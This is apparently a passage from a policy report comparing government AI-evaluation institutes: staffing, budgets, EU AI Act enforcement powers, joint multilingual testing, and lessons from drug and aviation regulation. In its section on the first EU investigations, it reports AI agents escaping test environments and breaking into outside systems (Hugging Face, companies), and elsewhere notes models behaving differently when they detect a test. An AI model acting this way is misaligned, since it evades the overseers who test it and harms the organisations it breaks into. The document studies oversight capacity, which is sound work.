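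These salaries are high for a government but not for AI. The top offer is about $190,000 a year, slightly less than the annualized pay of an Anthropic fellow in the United States. Fellows are new to the field, so the institute can't be attracting senior researchers by outbidding developers. It probably appeals to people who will take a moderate pay cut to work on public safety.

The money also pays for many jobs. In Weronika's data, the British institute advertised more than all the other public institutions combined. An applicant might hesitate to leave a developer for a government office with three technical staff, where one resignation could end a project, but joining an institute with more than a hundred people is less risky.

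London's labour market may help too. A Google DeepMind engineer can take a job at the institute without relocating, and can return later. This fits Marshall's argument about skilled workers and nearby employers well. But other things also attract researchers to London, such as its universities and a large training programme, so the institute might still recruit well if DeepMind left.

Security rules make people who already live in Britain more valuable to the institute, because some jobs require a clearance that is open only to people who have lived in the country for at least two years. An experienced evaluator in San Francisco may therefore be unable to start immediately, even with a good salary and a visa. A deploying region with a similar rule would need to train people at home or let newcomers start on less sensitive work.

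Testing OpenAI's models did not require being near the company, but being near people who had worked at frontier developers may have been important for building the team. A country could negotiate access to models from anywhere, but it would have to persuade experienced people to move there.

The institute's budget is also growing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the institute's share would add £40 million a year to a budget of about £60 million. The lab would give some British evaluators a second public employer.

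### The EU AI Office's staffing

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the UK's AI Security Institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate the most advanced models and request access to them. Developers that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The institute, a research organisation in London, gets early access to models only if companies agree.

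More than 125 people work at the AI Office, but only 36 belong to the unit that uses these powers, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has many duties besides testing models, so the unit is a better comparison with the British institute's technical staff of over 100. Even this comparison overstates the EU's technical staff, because enforcing a law also takes lawyers and administrators.

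The AI Office has had trouble filling posts. In autumn 2025 it had vacancies in important leadership positions, according to The Decoder. Internal bureaucracy made hiring take months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Rigid pay scales also made it hard to compete with companies. Because developers can make offers within weeks, slow hiring may lose good candidates even when they would have accepted the salary.

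Distance is a less convincing explanation. Brussels is about two hours from London by train and even closer to Paris, where France's leading AI developer is based. Legal barriers probably matter more. EU institutions normally hire citizens of member states, and British engineers no longer have the right to move freely to Brussels for work.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the EU to raise enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. That would mean growth of about 45% a year over four years, more than twice the 21% a year at which the listed safety organisations had been growing. Unless the EU also changes its pay and hiring rules, many of the new posts could stay empty.

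The office can reduce its need for staff by using outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission has since invited experts to another workshop on embedded evaluations, which presumably resemble METR's work inside Anthropic's offices.

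Contractors could give the EU skills it can't attract on its own pay scales. But Cohen and Levinthal's warning about bought expertise still applies, because the EU needs staff who can choose a contractor and recognise a poor test. If most qualified evaluators have worked in Berkeley or London, using contractors would improve the EU's oversight of individual models but leave it dependent on those clusters.

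The EU's powers are also limited before a model's release. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that developers' binding obligations begin when a model reaches the EU market. EU guidelines extend these obligations to some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The rules may not cover other unreleased models, and for those the office depends on the developer's goodwill, as Britain does.

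### Canada as a test case

Canada's case should help separate the effect of research talent from the effect of hosting frontier development. Canada has Mila, one of the organisations that led the most safety papers at the main conferences, but no leading AI developer. If strong research were enough, Canada should be able to build an evaluation body as capable as Britain's.

Canada has not given its institute enough money for a fair test. When the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, the government promised it C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. Part of the money supports outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that works with Mila and similar institutes in Toronto and Edmonton.

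Grants are a sensible use of Canada's small budget. The country already has researchers who can supervise students and choose good problems, and grants let the government benefit from their expertise without competing for staff. But a network of professors can't easily set aside other work for two weeks when a developer offers access to an unreleased model. That kind of testing requires a permanent team with secure computers and software it has already tried on other models.

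The Canadian institute doesn't appear to have a public record of frontier testing comparable to the British institute's. This could be because Canada has no leading developer, but the institute's budget or the decision to fund research in universities could also explain it. Canada shows that a country without a leading developer can have excellent safety researchers, but not that it can turn them into a strong evaluation body.

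Canada would be a much better test of whether proximity to a frontier developer matters if the government gave its institute a budget as large as Britain's and similar freedom over pay. Mila could then supply much of the research leadership. If the institute matched Britain within a few years, money and hiring rules would better explain the present gap. Proximity would look more important if the institute still struggled to hire people who knew how to run large models.

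### Institutes inside other institutions

Several governments have placed their institutes inside an existing agency, laboratory or university, or created a network of existing bodies. The table shows the range of arrangements. Japan and India are classed as deployment-only because neither has a model in Microsoft's top 200.

| Type of region | Body | Founded | Organisation | Public work includes |
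|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of a leading developer | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2024 | Research institute | A safety benchmark |
| Own developer, behind the frontier | INESIA, France | 2025 | Network of state bodies | Joint tests |
| | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Federal industry department | Research grants |
| | Korean AI Safety Institute | 2024 | State electronics laboratory | Tests of AI agents with Singapore |
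| Deployment only | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government IT agency | Evaluation guides |
| | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Tests of AI agents with South Korea |
| | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Network of research institutions | – |

Only Canada's body has a comparable figure for its current budget, and none has comparable figures for technical staff, pay rules or pre-deployment access. Comparing these bodies can therefore do little to settle which advantage matters most. Even complete budgets would be hard to compare, because a university may already pay the researchers and own the computers that its institute uses. An institute with a small budget may still have many people available to it.

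Basing the institute at Nanyang suits Singapore, a small country with one very strong university. Nanyang produces much of the country's influential safety research, so the institute has experienced researchers on the same campus. A university may also have more freedom to set pay than a ministry. But academics have good reasons to prefer developing a new method to repeating a routine test, even when a regulator needs the test repeated.

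Several Chinese organisations do related work, but none closely matches the British institute. The Beijing institute maintains ForesightSafety Bench, a set of safety tests, and the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to write a framework for managing frontier risks. Looking only for a single national institute would therefore understate the breadth of China's public research on frontier safety. These projects don't show how much access the organisations have to unreleased Chinese models.

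### The assessment of 24 countries

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a wider comparison of how prepared 24 countries were to deal with risks from frontier AI. They found that countries were much better at setting standards than at testing models or controlling their use.

| Area | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
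| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Red teaming, system evaluation and auditing | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Fewer than 40% of 24 countries means nine at most. Qiao and colleagues attribute the uneven progress in research and red teaming to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. This explanation fits the British experience, although their assessment didn't test it.

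The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public evidence. They counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and actions taken since January 2024, such as publishing a report or penalising a company. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator as S (the highest), A, B, C or D. "Relatively stable arrangements" means a grade of S or A.

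The grades follow fixed rules instead of adding up points. For safety research, the rule for an A is:

national research body or programme + (dedicated funding or official risk method) + national research report since 2024

A government could meet this standard by opening an office with five staff, publishing a way to classify AI risks and releasing one report. A country whose universities produced hundreds of excellent alignment papers would get only a C if its government had no research body, method for classifying risks or report. The rule is a reasonable measure of government organisation but a poor measure of how many people can do the research, and under it a careless report counts as much as a careful one.

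Under the rule for red teaming, a country gets an A if its institutions have published both an adversarial test of a particular system and an evaluation of a whole system or agent. A country can also qualify without a published adversarial test if it has a system-level evaluation, official guidance and a procedure for reviewing models before release. Companies' own safety reports count as evidence, so a country with a frontier developer could get an A largely through that company's work, even if its government had nobody able to check that work.

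Published arrangements can also stay on record after the skill behind them is gone. The US centre could stop publishing in the summer of 2026 and still get credit for safety research because of a 2024 report. A country that tests models in secret, meanwhile, may get a low grade. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists. They also distinguish adopting a rule from enforcing it, and require records of action for questions about enforcement. The assessment is therefore more demanding than a list of laws, but a record of an action is weak evidence of how well anyone carried it out.

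The assessment was Chinese-led. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published it, and everyone in the writing group worked there or at a Chinese research institution. Two of the assessment's three leaders work in Beijing, and the third, Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge. The wider group of contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as the British Standards Institution and the European group SaferAI.

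Zeng, who co-led the assessment, represents the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the kind of body that helps a country earn a good grade. The researchers were therefore partly judging their own country and institutions. Publishing the grading rules reduces this problem because others can apply them to any country, including China. The assessment also gives no overall scores or rankings, so it offers little opportunity to promote one country over another.

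The findings are weak evidence about poorer countries in general. The group of lower-middle- and low-income countries contains only India, Egypt and Ethiopia. Each has four grades for technical safety and evaluation, so changing one of the 12 grades moves the group's result by about eight percentage points. The researchers also chose countries partly because public information was available, and did not include Kenya, which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

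France, Germany and Italy also all receive credit for EU regulations. This accurately reflects the law, but a single EU decision can improve all three countries' grades, so they are not fully independent cases for testing the effect of having a frontier developer.

The sample of 24 countries includes all seven that have a model in Microsoft's top 200. If nearly half of the 24 have stable arrangements for safety research, that is ten or eleven countries, at least three of which have no model in the top 200. Governments can evidently establish and fund safety research without a strong national developer. The grades don't show whether their researchers are good enough to evaluate the newest models.

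### Which advantage matters most

Britain has every advantage that might explain a strong public evaluation body, so it is hard to attribute the weaker records elsewhere to the lack of any one of them.

| | Large budget | Flexible pay and hiring | Frontier developer's staff in the country or region | Strong public testing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | – | Yes | Not in 2026 |
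| European Union | – | No | Some | Not yet |
| Canada | No | – | Few | Not comparable to Britain's |

The best direct evidence is for pay and hiring freedom, because The Decoder describes how the EU lost candidates because of its rules. Budget size almost certainly matters too, since an institute with an eighth of another's budget can't employ as many testers or buy as much computing power. But these factors are hard to separate, because high salaries require a large budget, and a large budget achieves little if a ministry takes six months to make a job offer.

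Proximity to developers probably helps most with recruitment. The American case shows that proximity alone isn't enough, and Britain's tests of Californian models show that evaluators can do their daily work far from the company they are testing. No body in the comparison has matched Britain's without frontier developers' staff nearby, so proximity could still be necessary for building the first team. But this is weak evidence, because few governments have tried with a comparable budget.

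Britain's early start, its close intelligence ties with the United States and its access to an experienced cybersecurity agency are just as difficult to exclude as explanations. With only four reasonably informative cases and at least seven possible causes, many combinations of causes would fit the evidence equally well. The institute's capability is also uncertain. Early access and more than 30 tested models are signs of skill, but both also depend partly on developers' willingness to cooperate. A better test would give several institutes the same model with the same hidden fault and equal time to find it.

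Employment records could be more informative than another comparison of budgets. If most of the British institute's technical staff already lived in London when it hired them, and many had worked for a frontier developer there, the local labour market was probably important. If most moved from elsewhere or learned the work at the institute, similar funding would be more likely to produce similar results in a deploying region. Google's decision to concentrate its AI leadership in California may eventually provide another test. If DeepMind shrinks in London while the institute still recruits strong evaluators, being near a developer would look much less important.

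## What concentration means for oversight across countries

Few governments could build an AI institute like Britain's, and most don't need one. Distance from a developer makes some oversight tasks much harder than others. Vietnam's health ministry, for example, probably can't test an American model before its release, but it can check whether a released model gives safe medical advice in Vietnamese.

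### Five tasks and what they require

| Task | Being near the developer | Access | Local knowledge | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous abilities before release | Helps with hiring | Unreleased model, safeguards off | Little | Useful if the developer refuses |
| Checking a developer's claims | Often needed to read internal records | Internal records | Little | Useful if the developer refuses |
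| Testing local languages and uses | Not needed | Released product | Essential | Useful for getting records from local users |
| Investigating incidents | Helps in finding the cause | Logs, sometimes weights | Needed to establish the harm | Usually essential |
| Enforcing the law | Not needed | Enough to prove a breach | Some | Essential |

One good test for dangerous abilities can serve many countries, because a model that can break into a company network in London can do the same in Lagos. Repeating the test in 24 countries mainly helps to catch the first team's mistakes. A reliable check of a developer's safety claims is just as useful abroad, if the evaluators can publish their reasons. Leading companies have committed to opening their operations to outside evaluators, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), but access doesn't guarantee a reliable check,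 because an evaluator still has to know which records to ask for.

Tests of local languages and uses are less useful when done in another country. A team in London could translate medical questions into Kiswahili but would struggle to judge whether a Kenyan patient would understand the answers.

Incidents that cross borders are hard to investigate because the evidence is in two countries. Suppose an AI agent being tested in California breaks into the servers of a bank in Warsaw. Polish investigators can demand the bank's server logs, but the developer holds the transcripts of what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Unless the investigators have legal power over the developer, they can only ask for those transcripts.

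### The case for a few strong hubs

The tasks that are hardest to do from a distance are therefore the ones whose results are easiest to share, which is a good argument for concentrating them in a few hubs. A realistic simulated company network costs about the same to build whether one government or 24 use the results. Supporters of smaller institutes can reply that tests are software and easy to copy, so countries can share them without working in the same place. But a widely copied test may end up in training data, and developers may train their models to pass it, so institutes can share their best tests only with partners they trust to keep them secret.

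Hubs also make better use of scarce experts. Ten experienced evaluators can check each other's work and train beginners if they share an institute, but each may have nobody to consult if they work in separate ministries. However, hubs draw people away from places with few to spare. A hub could share some of the benefit by hosting staff from other governments for a year or two before they return home.

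Early warning is the third advantage. An institute with access to unreleased models may learn of a danger months before the public does. This helps other countries only if the institute can tell them, and developers' confidentiality rules or its own government may prevent that. The receiving country also needs someone who can judge how serious the warning is. A ministry with no technical staff might ignore an urgent warning or close a useful service because of a minor one.

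### What can go wrong with hubs

One government can cut off testers everywhere else, as the June export order did. A hub in London would not have helped, because the order covered British testers too. Hubs in several countries protect against one government closing or censuring its own institute, but not against an American order that binds the developers. Open-weight models offer some protection, but testers who rely on them work some months behind the frontier.

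Hubs may also share blind spots. Suppose a fraction *c* of serious faults can't be found with the methods everyone uses, and each team has a chance *q* of missing any other fault. The chance that *n* teams all miss a given fault is:

P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If *c* is 20% and *q* is 12.5%, one team misses 30% of faults and three teams together miss 20.2%. Adding more teams can't bring the figure below 20%. Three teams with unrelated methods, each missing 30%, would together miss only 2.7%. A new institute therefore adds most when its methods differ from those of existing teams. Evaluators who all trained in Berkeley or London under the same mentors may well think alike. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise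 and to let them say publicly where they disagree.

People also move between developers and the bodies that oversee them, and an evaluator who hopes to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. The letter's signatories want evaluation organisations that developers don't own, that have no other significant business with developers, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. Those rules deal with money but do little about friendships and job prospects. A long ban on returning to industry would do more, but it would also deter many of the people who know most about frontier models. In such a small field, a more practical rule would require evaluators to disclose their past employers and stay off cases involving those employers.

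A hub will also tend to study what worries the government that funds it. The British institute concentrates on security threats, so it is unlikely to prioritize wrong medical advice in Kiswahili. Defenders of hubs can fairly reply that Kenyans should do that work. This gap is therefore a reason to fund local teams as well as hubs, and it matters most if governments use a foreign hub as an excuse for having no evaluators of their own.

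### If 24 countries each wanted 100 evaluators

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries. If each wanted 100 technical evaluators, about the size of the British institute's technical staff, they would need 2,400 in total. The 2025 count found about 600 full-time equivalents in all technical safety research, and many of them were not evaluators. Even if the true total is in the low thousands, the field could not supply 2,400 evaluators without abandoning most of its other work.

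Money is a smaller problem, at least for rich countries. Twenty-four institutes, each with the British institute's budget of about $80 million, would cost about $1.9 billion a year.

Training capacity has grown quickly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows were due to finish technical programmes in 2026, almost enough to fill the posts in a single year. But nearly all of them would be beginners. If one experienced evaluator can supervise five others, one in six posts would need an experienced person.

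| Arrangement | Evaluators | Experienced evaluators among them |
|---|---|---|
| 24 national institutes of 100 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 4 hubs of 150 and 24 local teams of 20 | 1,080 | 180 |
| 4 hubs of 150 only | 600 | 100 |

The team sizes are guesses, but the mixed arrangement needs fewer than half as many people as 24 full institutes, and every country still has someone to test local uses and question a hub's findings. Each local team would need three or four experienced members, a realistic number to recruit from abroad or train through long visits.

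Some of the 2026 fellows will be able to supervise others in a few years, so countries could start with small teams and expand them later. This works only if the fellows find jobs in the meantime.

### Europe's legal powers

The EU has gained legal powers faster than it has hired technical staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can use the powers over general-purpose models it gained on 2 August. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't see what they test. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage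 and preliminary evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers go further than the access Anthropic gives METR voluntarily, but using them requires staff. METR's work inside Anthropic on a single risk took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Similar work on three risks at each of four developers would take 30 people (4 × 3 × 2.5), most of the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission gave a slightly higher figure in June, over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds.

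The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with these ties, but a strict reading would rule out many experienced evaluators, since developers are the main customers for private testing.

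A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, with at most three from any one country, advises the European Commission. Many of the panel's specialists built their careers in the existing clusters. For example, Adam Gleave co-founded the safety research group FAR.AI in Berkeley, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo in London. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel gives the EU access to far more expertise than it has on staff, but its members have other jobs and can't spend months examining a developer's systems.

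### The first investigations

Those incidents are the first test of the EU's powers. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its own models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

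In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

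The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. But developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing control of them, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer also matters for other companies, since Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

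Legal power has already helped a little, since both companies answered questions that their voluntary documents had left open. The Commission now has to judge whether the answers are technically adequate, which is harder. The legal uncertainty alone could explain why it had opened no formal proceedings four months after its powers began, so their absence isn't good evidence of a staff shortage.

Few countries could copy the EU's approach. Developers take the EU's threats seriously because they want to sell in its very large market, whereas a company that disliked Kenya's demands might leave Kenya. Other governments also will not automatically learn what the EU's investigations find, because the Commission must protect business secrets in its files and its outside experts must keep what they see confidential.

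### What joint tests found about languages and agents

Countries can also pool their evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the EU and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced that the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

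Two of the network's joint exercises tested models in several languages. Singapore ran the tests, and other members translated prompts and judged the responses. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer harmful requests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems. The table covers the agent tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led separate cybersecurity tests.

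| | Vij and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the models did | Answered prompts | Carried out tasks with simulated tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Models tested | Two open-weight | One closed, one open-weight |
| Full test set in each language | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Main result | Other languages within about 10–15% of English | Average pass rates of 46% (closed) and 23% (open-weight) |

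Agents could fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools, so their low pass rates don't mean that most failures were dangerous. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because of execution problems. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Seah and colleagues ran each test only once. They present the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods, and it is more informative about those methods than about which model is safer.

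Results in English did not reliably predict results in other languages. In the agent test, the closed model did better in English, but the open-weight model did not. Some of the problems in the earlier exercise would be hard to notice from outside. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among other languages, models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models avoided blunt refusals, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness in those cultures. An evaluator who doesn't know these conventions could mistake a polite refusal for agreement.

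A hub could save labour by having AI models grade the transcripts, but the grades may be unreliable. In the agent test, one AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, for instance passing an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. AI grading could therefore make a model look safer in Kiswahili than it is, and few evaluators at the main hubs know the language well enough to check.

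Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, while the other tasks came from public test sets. Kenya thus added its own tests to a shared set despite having no frontier developer, although ten tasks are too few to cover fraud in East Africa.

Participants in the exercises did not get early access to frontier models. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although its centre attends the network's meetings. In February 2026 NIST said that the centre would continue to advocate for American interests there. Joint testing could provide early warning only if developers let the network, or several of its members, test models before release.

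### New international bodies

Qiao and colleagues found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about AI risks and practise responding to them together. They recommend sharing incident reports and coordinating evaluations so that results are comparable. Three newer initiatives could help with different parts of this.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country, and summarise existing research without recommending policies. This gives governments with few experts a summary that no single developer or country controls. But the panel doesn't test models, and it can't summarise evidence that companies keep secret. It is therefore more useful for long-term planning than for warning about dangers in unreleased models.

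China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its intended headquarters. The organisation could give deploying regions a source of training and technical help that doesn't depend on Washington. Those regions would still depend on a government whose country has frontier developers, and relying on two such governments is safer than relying on one, but only if both share useful evidence. China could contribute most to oversight by using the organisation to offer early access to its developers' unreleased models.

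Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from criminals.

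The government has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which may be more useful than the principles. The institute could probably manage to lend 20 countries five evaluators each for a month, which would take 100 person-months, or about eight people for a year. However, it got access to unreleased models through agreements with developers, who might not let it share what it learned.

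Any agreement on independent checks would need the support of the countries that host the developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs support from both the United States and China. Britain also sets a weak example, because it is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Britain passes that law, developers there can refuse the kind of checks it wants other countries to accept.

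### How medicine and aviation rely on foreign regulators

Most countries don't repeat every test of a new medicine. The World Health Organization calls it "reliance" when a regulator gives significant weight to another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for the final decision. Even strong regulators do this. Since January 2024, Britain has had a faster route for medicines already approved in places such as the United States, the EU, Japan or Singapore.

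Aviation works in a similar way. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new design, and other countries usually focus their review on selected parts of that work. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification, and two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and Europe one day before. The European regulator then reviewed the design and flew its own tests before letting the aircraft return. Foreign regulators could act sooner because they had the expertise and legal authority to stop relying on the American decision.

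Other countries don't yet have much AI oversight to rely on. The American and British AI institutes test models by agreement with the companies, which can release models without their approval. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug until the company hands over its trial results. Medicines regulators also work to broadly similar standards and can often read one another's full reports, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about methods and don't always publish their findings.

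AI models also differ from drugs. A tablet sold in Nairobi should have the same contents as the one regulators assessed in Washington, but an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test, and it may be less safe in another language or when connected to new tools. A foreign assessment of a model's ability to hack a network may still be valid in Kenya, but an assessment of its medical advice in English may not be.

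Aviation's rules for investigating accidents may be more useful to regions that deploy AI than its rules for certification. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built are entitled to take part. Ethiopia led the investigation of its 2019 crash and sent the flight recorders to France, where specialists had the equipment to read them.

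A similar agreement for AI would let Polish investigators lead the inquiry into the break-in at the Warsaw bank. The developer would have to hand over the agent's transcripts, and a hub in another country could help analyse them. Poland would need a few people able to ask the right questions, but not an institute of 100. Developers would first have to keep complete records, as airlines must, and be able to find them all, which Anthropic failed to do in July.
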